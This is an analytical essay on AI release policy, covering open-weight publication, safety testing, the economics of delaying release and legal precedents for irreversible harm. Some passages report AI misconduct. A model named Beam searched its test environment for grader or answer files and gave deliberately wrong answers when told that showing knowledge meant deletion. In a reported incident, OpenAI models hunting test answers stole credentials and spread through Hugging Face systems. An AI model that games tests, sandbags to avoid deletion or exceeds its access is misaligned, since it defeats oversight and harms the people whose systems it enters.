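Requiring developers to rule out danger can also become a ban in practice. David Krueger, a critic of "evidence-based" AI policy, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes him alongside a warning from Anthropic about a later model. Anthropic said that same month that clearly ruling out the next level of danger, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, might soon be "difficult or impossible".

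No test can prove a model safe for every user and purpose, as Krueger rightly says, but a trial can put an upper limit on how much a model helps a particular kind of person with a particular task. A regulator could make the standard workable by saying in advance how large an increase in success the developer must rule out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the confidence interval for the effect on novices' success extends to a ratio of 2.62, so the models would fail if the threshold were a doubling but pass if it were a tripling. Tse and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for open weights, which would mean choosing a lower one for those models.

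It is easy to read too much into a failure to find an effect when no limit is stated. Before publishing Beam, Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, a difference due mostly to one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. The company acknowledged that the sample was small but concluded that neither model offers novices material help.

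The trial cannot support that conclusion. Everyone in it had access to a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but not measure how much either helps compared with having no model. The user who scored 56 may have been lucky or unusually able. But where one successful attacker could cause a catastrophe, that score is the one to investigate.

### Why tests can miss a danger

A model can become more capable after its release because people connect it to new tools and train it further. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology systems, with fewer errors in sequence analysis and protocols, appeared after their trial. Users can also get better results by trying repeatedly. In a test of designing DNA that suppliers' screening would fail to recognize, Beam's average score was 28%, but the average of its best attempts out of three was 52%, though an attacker would still have to identify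 the best attempt.

This limit is a reason for caution with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them if new tools make the model dangerous. Testing a copy of the model trained for misuse, as OpenAI did, only partly solves the problem, because testers cannot try tools that don't exist yet.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. During its biology tasks, Beam searched the test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful. In another experiment, researchers told models that showing advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion, then looked for deliberately wrong answers. Beam gave such answers often enough for Reflection AI to measure how well a second model could detect them, and the second model was highly accurate. The company also warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

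A good test score is less reassuring if the model may be hiding an ability. This is another reason for caution, and a reason to want evidence from real use, where there is no test to recognize. A developer can exercise some caution and gather some of this evidence by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but for only eleven days, which is little time to notice rare misuse.

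### Why tests can exaggerate a danger

Nobody carries out the attacks in these studies, so the experts who graded the plans for Gupta and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone tried. In biology, their average estimates of the chance that a plan would deliver a weapon were low, around 7% by the study's more cautious measure, even though they rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's.

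The laboratory trial shows how far a good answer can be from a finished experiment, even though its participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because the organizers set up the laboratory and supplied the equipment and materials. Tests also cannot measure how many people want to cause harm, or how many would give up after the first failure.

These limits favour waiting for evidence from real use, or at least count against treating a high score as proof of harm. Only real use shows directly how often people turn a capability into harm. That is a good reason to wait when the harm is common and limited, but not when it could be a pandemic. In that case, the best substitute is a more realistic trial that gives trained participants more time and includes the task of obtaining the materials.

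### Whose abilities should a test imitate?

Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on who is using it. A expert may need help with one calculation, while a beginner may need help with everything. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the likely attackers before they test, using six attributes:

- skill with AI, from writing prompts to changing the weights and beyond;
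- knowledge of the dangerous subject;
- organization, from one person to an institution;
- facilities and equipment;
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million;
- time, from under a day to more than six months.

Each attribute has five levels, except facilities, which has four. The paper compares this to medical trials, where researchers often publish their analysis plan in advance so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results.

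Current practice is much vaguer. The paper examined the safety policies of 12 developers. Magic, a maker of coding models, describes one hypothetical hacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Amazon describes its biological attacker only as "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers at all. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of the kind.

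Applied to the biology trials, the attributes show how differently researchers have imagined the attacker:

| Trial | Participants | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | A laboratory and materials | Eight weeks |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | Some college biology, but no completed degree in it | An imagined budget of $7,500 | One or two planning sessions |
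| Reflection AI | No scientific education | Only the assigned model | Five hours |

None of these trials provides much evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model in six months, even though a published model would be available to such a person too. A regulator who saw only the headline results could easily miss this limitation.

Profiling makes such gaps visible, but someone still has to decide which attackers matter. The levels allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer can test only a few, and one that wants to release its model has a reason to pick the least capable attackers. Writing the profile down before the test prevents the developer from changing it afterwards, but the developer can still pick a convenient profile at the start unless someone else makes or approves the choice.

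## When is holding a model back worth its cost?

A thorough test can take months, and nobody benefits from the model during that time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether anyone could undo the release, what the developer would learn by waiting, and whether attackers would get the same help elsewhere in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the basic argument for waiting in the 1970s, while thinking about land. A government unsure whether to dam a wild valley can wait and build later, but it cannot get the valley back after building. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a planner who expects to learn more about the valley's value should be slower to build than one who ignores that prospect, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude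 Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year. Information helps only someone who can still act on it, so keeping the choice open has value, which economists call quasi-option value.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a finished model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years. It has a 4% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 400. If the developer can recall the model after the first year, the loss stops at 40.

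A developer that publishes the weights now gets both years of benefits but cannot recall a dangerous model:

10 + 10 − (4% × 400) = 4

A developer that offers only a hosted model can withdraw it after a year. It then loses the second year's benefits if the model proves dangerous, but avoids most of the damage:

10 + (96% × 10) − (4% × 40) = 18

Now suppose the developer waits a year for a test that reveals the truth. It gives up the first year's benefits and releases the model only if it is safe:

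96% × 10 = 9.6

If the developer learns nothing from the test, only one year of benefits is left. Publishing the weights would then be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so keeping them, which is worth 0, is better. Releasing a hosted model for the second year would still be worth 10 − 1.6 = 8.4.

| Choice | Published weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4 | 18 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 9.6 | 9.6 |
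| Wait a year for a useless test | 0 | 8.4 |

When a model's weights will be published, waiting for a perfect test is worth more than twice as much as releasing at once. Releasing at once is better for a hosted model, because a year of use reveals the danger while causing only tolerable harm. Waiting for a useless test is a mistake in both cases. Anyone arguing for a delay therefore has to show both that nobody can undo the release and that the developer will learn something by waiting.

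Waiting for a test that never raises false alarms is better than publishing at once only if the test catches more than about 64% of dangerous models. False alarms matter less, because blocking a safe model is a loss of 10, while publishing a dangerous one is a loss of 400. A test that catches every dangerous model could wrongly flag half of the safe ones and still be worth waiting for.

The answer also depends on the 4% chance of catastrophe. At 2%, publishing now is worth 12 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 9.8, so two experts whose estimates were 2% and 4% would disagree about waiting even if they agreed on everything else. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that precisely, so the calculation is more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding a real case.

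The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich used this kind of reasoning to interpret the precautionary principle, the idea that governments need not wait for certainty before acting against serious harm. They argue that caution now makes sense partly because better knowledge is coming. But they also found that the prospect of learning can justify taking more risk today, since someone who will know more later can also adjust later, as with the hosted model in the example.

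The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that regulators facing irreversible harm should give something up to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. In the example, the developer should give up no more than 5.6 for the perfect test, on top of the year it loses, because beyond that, publishing immediately would be better. Sunstein also points out that precautions can cause irreversible losses. If attackers break into a hospital while its defenders are waiting for a model that could have found the flaw, releasing the model later will not undo the damage.

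### Harms that only use reveals

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that laboratory tests will teach us little about many harms. A summary of his work by the journal Economic Policy, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. AI might discourage students by making their homework easy to fake, or it might give them a patient tutor. Testers can't observe how schools will adapt to it by examining the AI alone. If a harm can be discovered only through use, delaying release by a year means losing a year of benefits without learning any more about the harm.

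In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that society should adopt AI gradually at first and speed up later. They found that a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption if the damage it does is proportional to the productivity gains. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans objects that their calculations assume what he calls "lab learning", in which people learn about the harm just from the passing of time, however few of them use the technology.

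Gans works out what changes if people can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. In his calculations, a planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in a first period, then decides again in a second. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption always reveals the harm and 10% adoption has a 10% chance of revealing it.

This can justify a release that has an expected loss in its first year. Suppose the chance that the hosted model in the earlier example is dangerous were 30%. The first year would be worth 10 − (30% × 40) = −2. But by the end of it the developer would know whether the model was safe, and a safe model would bring another 10 in the second year. The two years together would be worth −2 + (70% × 10) = 5. Counting what the developer learns raises the chance of danger below which the model is worth releasing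 from 25% to 40%.

Gans summarizes how the chance to learn should change the pace of early adoption. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI based on current evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn of harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
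| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should not change |

Even a pessimist may want to speed up a change that nobody can reverse. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year and, if it is dangerous, losses of 40 a year, and that the chance of danger is 25%. The benefits and expected losses cancel out, so universal adoption and no adoption are both worth 0. Letting half the population adopt it first is worth about 1.9 over two years because, if AI is dangerous, there is an even chance of finding out in time to protect the other half, although the first half cannot reverse its adoption.

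This result does not carry over to publishing a model's weights, because a developer cannot publish them to only half the population. Gans uses irreversibility to mean the difficulty of switching back to an older technology, and the planner still controls how many people switch to the new one. A developer has that control over a hosted service but loses it after publishing the weights. In a shorter essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for small-scale experiments that can identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Limited hosted access fits that description much better than a public download.

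A developer can combine the two by hosting the model for a year and then publishing the weights if no danger has appeared. In the first example, this is worth 18, the same as keeping the model hosted, if a year of use would reveal any danger. The hosted year may bring smaller benefits because some users need a model they can run privately. But the plan does as well as a year's wait for a perfect test even if the hosted year brings only 1.6 instead of 10.

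Hosting a model, however, shows only what people do with the safeguards on. A year of hosting would probably reveal whether a model flatters its users or gives bad medical advice. It would reveal much less about what a terrorist could do with a copy stripped of its safeguards. A developer learns more about that danger by training a copy for misuse and testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Gans's planner also grows more confident that a technology is safe with every period in which no harm appears. This is reasonable when harm is easy to see, but after an open-weight release the developer cannot see what people do on their own machines, and a year without reported harm may only mean that nobody traced the damage. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the first clear sign of harm could be the pandemic itself. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity,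 which he compares to the harms of earlier information technology. His argument is strong for harms that start small and are easy to see.

Better defences make it less important to learn how harmful a model is before release. If DNA screening and similar measures cut the possible loss in the first example from 400 to below 260, publishing at once would be better than waiting for a perfect test. Another option is to make developers pay for damage afterwards. In a separate paper, Gans found that liability works better than restricting models beforehand in many scenarios, depending on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Liability is less useful for open-weight models, since a victim has to show which model the attacker used and find someone who can afford to pay.

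### Whom a delay holds back

So far the example has assumed that attackers cannot do the damage unless the developer releases its model. If they can get equally good help elsewhere, holding the model back gives up the benefits without preventing the loss. Suppose there is an even chance that they can. Publishing the weights now then adds only half the expected loss and is worth 20 − 8 = 12, which is more than the value of waiting a year for a perfect test.

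Attackers and defenders may find substitutes for a withheld model at different speeds. A state agency might steal the model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or train its own model on a hosted model's answers, while a small hospital has few such options. Commey uses this difference in a mathematical comparison of release policies that covers skilled attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organizations.

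Commey gives skilled attackers and defenders an acquisition rate each, which measures how quickly they find an adequate substitute while the developer withholds its model. The chance that someone has found one grows with time:

chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Commey's starting values have skilled attackers obtaining a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, or after average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, an attacker would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Commey shows that restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when the attackers' rate is higher.

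If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, publication favours the attackers instead. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publishing a model equally useful to both adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'.

Even when skilled attackers are faster, publication may do more harm than good. Opportunistic attackers seldom look for substitutes, so a public release gives them almost the full capability. A capability can also be more useful for attack than for defence. Nobody can recall published weights, so any losses they cause can persist.

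It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders are faster in practice. Defenders' speed depends partly on policy, since a developer can give them early access, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners. The calculation also treats the two groups' searches as independent. When a company like Moonshot publishes a strong model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day, which removes much of the difference between them. Commey acknowledges that the calculation leaves out such shared shocks.

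### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. This protects people only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With a head start of t years, the chance of success is:

(D ÷ (D + A)) × (1 − e^(−(D + A) × t))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection (a rate of D = 0.5 per year), skilled attackers take three months to find a substitute (A = 4 per year), and the head start lasts one year. The defenders succeed 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would raise that only to 11.1%.

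With Commey's starting values, under which defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. A developer that promises a head start should therefore say how quickly defenders can install repairs, because the length of the head start alone is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

Commey then uses a computer to compare four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access.

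| Policy | Who gets the model | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users whom the provider admits | 18.3% |
| Defender-first release | Selected defenders, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Immediate publication, with or without strong safeguards, does best in just over half of the combinations. Commey warns against reading this share as the probability that publishing a given model is the right choice, because the computer spreads the combinations evenly over ranges that Commey chose, and nobody has estimated how likely each combination is. When Commey widened the ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Narrower ranges cut the controlled-access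 share to 7.7%.

How often controlled access does best depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the attackers' speed. It does best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range of attacker speeds, its share falls only from 25.3% to 12.9%. A regulator would learn more from an estimate of how many casual attackers a release would enable than from the overall shares.

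Commey's ranges also seem too narrow for the worst dangers. Published weights can't be recalled, and Commey treats this as a one-time cost, with a starting value of 0.38 for safeguarded weights and a maximum of 0.90 in the widest range. Commey's formulas imply that, with the other inputs at their starting values, permanent controlled access is better than a head start of up to two years only if this cost exceeds about 1.2. A model that could help cause a pandemic might easily justify a higher figure. The comparison is more useful for ordinary cyberattacks, where losses are serious but limited.

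### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

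AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that an attacker might face in a real company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well on three new, better-protected networks as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap using the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The gap can be smaller in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro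 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Withholding the weights of a leading model has a limited effect when other companies may publish a comparable model within half a year. A particular attacker may get similar capabilities sooner by stealing a model, or later if they lack the hardware to run a large open-weight one. The length of the delay also depends on whether other companies keep publishing their models.

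A few months can also make a large difference to what attackers can do. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access.

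GLM-5.2 was therefore an inadequate substitute for K3 in this task, so publishing K3 added to what attackers could do. K3 was itself a poor substitute for the best hosted models. On another test, in which a model must turn known browser flaws into working attacks, the leading models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. Publishing the weights of one of those leading models would have given attackers a capability that no open-weight model then had.

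AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Regulators can use this time to gather evidence, because people have usually been using a hosted model for several months before an open-weight model reaches about the same level of skill. If "demonstrated harm" includes harm from similar models, harm from the hosted model could justify restricting the open-weight one before its release. Evidence from hosted use is limited, though, because safeguards may have prevented harm that an open-weight model would allow.

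Holding open-weight models back also has a cost that is easy to measure. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. For the same money, a small security team could check about 45 times as much with the cheaper model, and so could an attacker.

A substitute for a withheld model can come from any country. Amodei's statement on Anthropic's website accepts that mandatory testing would therefore have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Without such cooperation, a country that delays its own open-weight models may mainly slow down its own defenders.

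### What the Hugging Face investigation shows

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case of defenders needing an open-weight model. OpenAI's models were looking in the site's datasets for the answers to a hacking test, Fortune (2026) reported. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

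According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI monitoring helped it notice the intrusion. After hosted models refused to process the attack code, its staff used GLM-5.2 to do the analysis, which took hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company.

The disclosure did not name the hosted models, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later post in which Hugging Face identified them as Claude Opus and Fable. The article argues from the incident that the guardrails of hosted models can create security problems. This is a fair conclusion, since the incident shows that safeguards can stop a legitimate defender at a bad moment and that running a model privately protects sensitive data.

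The incident does not show that hosted models should have weaker safeguards, and Hugging Face says so. It recommends that, before an attack happens, companies choose and check a model they can run themselves. The incident also does not show how often hosted models refuse defenders, or how quickly a provider could have lifted the restriction for a trusted customer. Commey notes that nobody ran the same investigation with different models for comparison, so GLM-5.2's own contribution is uncertain.

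Hugging Face's investigation is also weak evidence for publishing the most capable models immediately. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best hosted models in hacking ability, but it was good enough for the investigation. A rule that delayed only models more dangerous than GLM-5.2 would still have let Hugging Face use that model.

Defenders could also get this kind of help without a public release. Commey suggests that operators of critical systems keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have confirmed. The vetted model would not have to be publicly available. The emergency mode would suit organizations that cannot afford the hardware to run a large model, but they would have to send their attack data to the provider. Attackers might also try to steal a responder's login, so Commey wants providers to test the mode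 against stolen credentials and review each use afterwards.

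## How have courts and regulators treated harm that cannot be undone?

American law has no single rule for how much proof a government needs before acting against a possible harm. Some statutes let officials act on a risk, others require a firmer finding, and the drug laws require the seller to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Governments usually need the strongest proof when they try to stop a publication. Releasing a model's weights resembles both selling a product and publishing a document.

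### Products and pollutants

| Danger | Who had to prove something | What they had to prove | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol (1976) | The government | A significant risk of harm | Before limiting a product already on sale |
| Benzene at work (1980) | The government | That a significant risk was more likely than not under the existing limit | Before tightening the limit |
| Asbestos (1991) | The government | An unreasonable risk that no milder rule would reduce enough | Before banning a product already on sale |
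| New drugs (since 1962) | The manufacturer | Safety and effectiveness | Before sale |

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to improve engine performance. Scientists worried about it from the start, but its effects were hard to isolate because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell from a blood sample where the lead came from. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed this if emissions "will endanger the public health". The manufacturers argued that the phrase required proof of actual harm.

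In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit voted five to four to uphold a rule limiting lead in gasoline, rejecting the argument that the agency had to prove actual harm. A smaller panel of the court had struck down the rule a year earlier for lack of factual proof. The majority reasoned that a danger can exist even if no harm follows, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. It also refused to set a minimum probability of harm, because danger depends on severity as well, so a small chance of grave harm can justify a rule just as a large chance of lesser harm can. The majority warned that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation".

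The same act set a stricter test for listing a pollutant for national air-quality standards, a more disruptive measure that forced the states to draw up plans. The EPA first had to find that the pollutant had an actual adverse effect on health or welfare. Congress had therefore put both a demonstrated-harm standard and a precautionary standard in the same law.

The harmful error with lead was waiting half a century before restricting its use in petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. Manufacturers had disputed that petrol contributed much to that level.

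Four years after the *Ethyl* decision, the Supreme Court required stronger evidence of harm from a different agency, under a different statute, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was weak. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

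Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" posed a significant risk. The agency objected that it would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed, and explained how much room it still had:

- It did not need an exact probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly inhaling petrol vapour.
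- It did not need scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.
- It could require medical tests and air monitoring even below the limit, then tighten the limit if the results were bad.

The benzene decision therefore gives little support to anyone who wants governments to wait for injuries. It is closer to the marginal-risk reading of demonstrated harm, since OSHA had to show that exposure between the new limit and the old one mattered. It is also a narrow precedent. Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, pointed out in *A Note on the Benzene Case* that the justices had split three-one-one-four and conclusively settled only the validity of this one regulation.

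OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. The delay exposed some workers to more benzene for nine years, though probably fewer workers than the old limit suggests. Of 496 exposed petrochemical workers the industry reported on in the early 1970s, only 60 had breathed more than 1 part per million. There was also some reason to demand proof, because a report that helped persuade OSHA to issue an emergency rule in 1977 had wrongly described past exposures at two factories as generally below 15 parts per million.

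### The asbestos ban

The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, after spending ten years on the rule and reviewing more than a hundred studies. There was no serious doubt that asbestos causes cancer. The agency expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit nevertheless overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

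The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. The judges read this as ranking the EPA's options by strictness, with warning labels among the mildest and a total ban the strictest. On that reading, the EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of each option and show that the milder ones would not be enough. Instead, it had compared only two options, no further regulation under the act and an end to all asbestos manufacturing.

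The court also objected that the EPA had not studied the substitutes, some of which were carcinogens themselves. This criticism was fair, and it applies to AI too, since a government that blocks one model should consider what people will use instead. The court's treatment of costs is more debatable. It complained that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. But the EPA had counted only the lives saved before 2000, and asbestos often kills decades after exposure. The judges criticized that short period too, but still cited the resulting figures as evidence that the cost was excessive.

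Rothschild (2024), in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, writes that after the ruling the EPA gave up trying to prohibit chemicals under the act, which was long regarded as having no practical effect. In November 1991, the Fifth Circuit clarified that the EPA could keep its ban on asbestos products that companies had already stopped making. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and that December the agency chose asbestos as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under the revised law (EPA, 2021). In 2024, 45 years after it began work on an asbestos rule, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported.

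Asbestos had killed people, so it met even the strictest reading of demonstrated harm. The ban still failed in court because the government also had to prove that nothing milder would work, and it did not. Under Buytaert's test for AI models, blocking a release is similarly justified only if other duties could not prevent the danger in time. A law based on that test would need to say how thoroughly a regulator must examine each alternative. Otherwise, a court could strike down a well-founded restriction for the same reason.

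### Drug approval

Drug laws reverse the burden of proof, placing it on the manufacturer. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Since 1962, a new drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it, and the manufacturer must show that it is effective as well as safe.

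The change in 1962 followed the thalidomide disaster, in which thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, were born with malformed limbs after their mothers took the sedative. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking its American distributor for better safety data. Under the drug laws, she could block it because the company had not shown it was safe, without having to show that it caused birth defects.

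This system also makes errors. In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", in which British patients got some useful heart medicines years before Americans did. Few people notice a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug, so regulators have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Testing also misses some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

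Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, offer drug approval as one model for AI, because regulators follow a drug from early research to monitoring after sale. They also note that governments usually create such systems only after a catastrophe, which they argue would be too late for an AI system more capable than people. Governments did act after the harm with drugs, and now require manufacturers to produce evidence in advance because earlier drugs killed or injured people.

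### Where these comparisons break down

Governments could act late against lead, benzene and Vioxx and still prevent further harm. Refiners could stop adding lead to petrol, although the lead already in soil and in children's bodies remained. Merck could stop supplying Vioxx, and patients would use up or throw away the pills they had. Stopping the original supplier achieves much less once a model's weights are public. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model into something its developer never tested, whereas a drug stays the same after it is sold. These differences are reasons to demand evidence earlier for open weights than for most chemicals.

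Other differences make the drug standard hard to apply to AI models. A drug trial gives the product to patients and records what happens to them, but tests of AI models can only imitate an attack. A drug usually has a few intended uses, while a general-purpose model has thousands. A law that copied the drug standard literally could therefore become a ban on capable open-weight models.

### When a government tries to stop a publication

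A prior restraint is a government order that forbids someone from publishing something. American courts distrust such orders more than punishments after publication, partly because people cannot judge whether a censor was right to block something they never see.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the material. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers, holding that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The justices did not agree on what would meet that burden. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.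 Mark and Scher treat those three words as the test a government would have to pass.

The government predicted that publishing the Pentagon Papers would cause grave damage. Erwin Griswold, who argued its case as solicitor general, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

Eight years after the Pentagon Papers, a federal judge did stop a publication. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a bomb at home from the article. But it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and Warren thought this satisfied Stewart's test. He weighed the magazine's temporary loss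 of a precious right, if he wrongly stopped the article, against the possibility of nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it.

Warren's comparison resembles the reasoning in *Ethyl*, because the severity of the possible harm made up for its low probability. But it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's word "surely". Higher courts never settled the matter, because the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The order had lasted about six months and failed because the government could not stop everyone who had worked out the design from publishing it. The magazine published the article in November.

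### Files that stay online

A dispute about printable guns is the closest precedent for open weights. In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit, began posting files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts, including a single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the pistol files hundreds of thousands of times, and copies remained on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

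Defense Distributed sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it publish while the case continued. By two votes to one, the judges refused in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). They compared what would happen if each side lost now and won later:

- If the court refused permission and the group eventually won, it would have lost its right to publish for a time.
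- If the court gave permission and the government eventually won, every file posted in the meantime would stay online, "hosted by foreign websites" and available worldwide.

A temporary permission to publish would therefore have been permanent in practice. The group replied that its first files were already everywhere, so the order protected nobody. The majority answered that the group also wanted to post many new files, and that most of the potential harm had not yet happened. An AI regulator could reason the same way about a model more dangerous than those already public.

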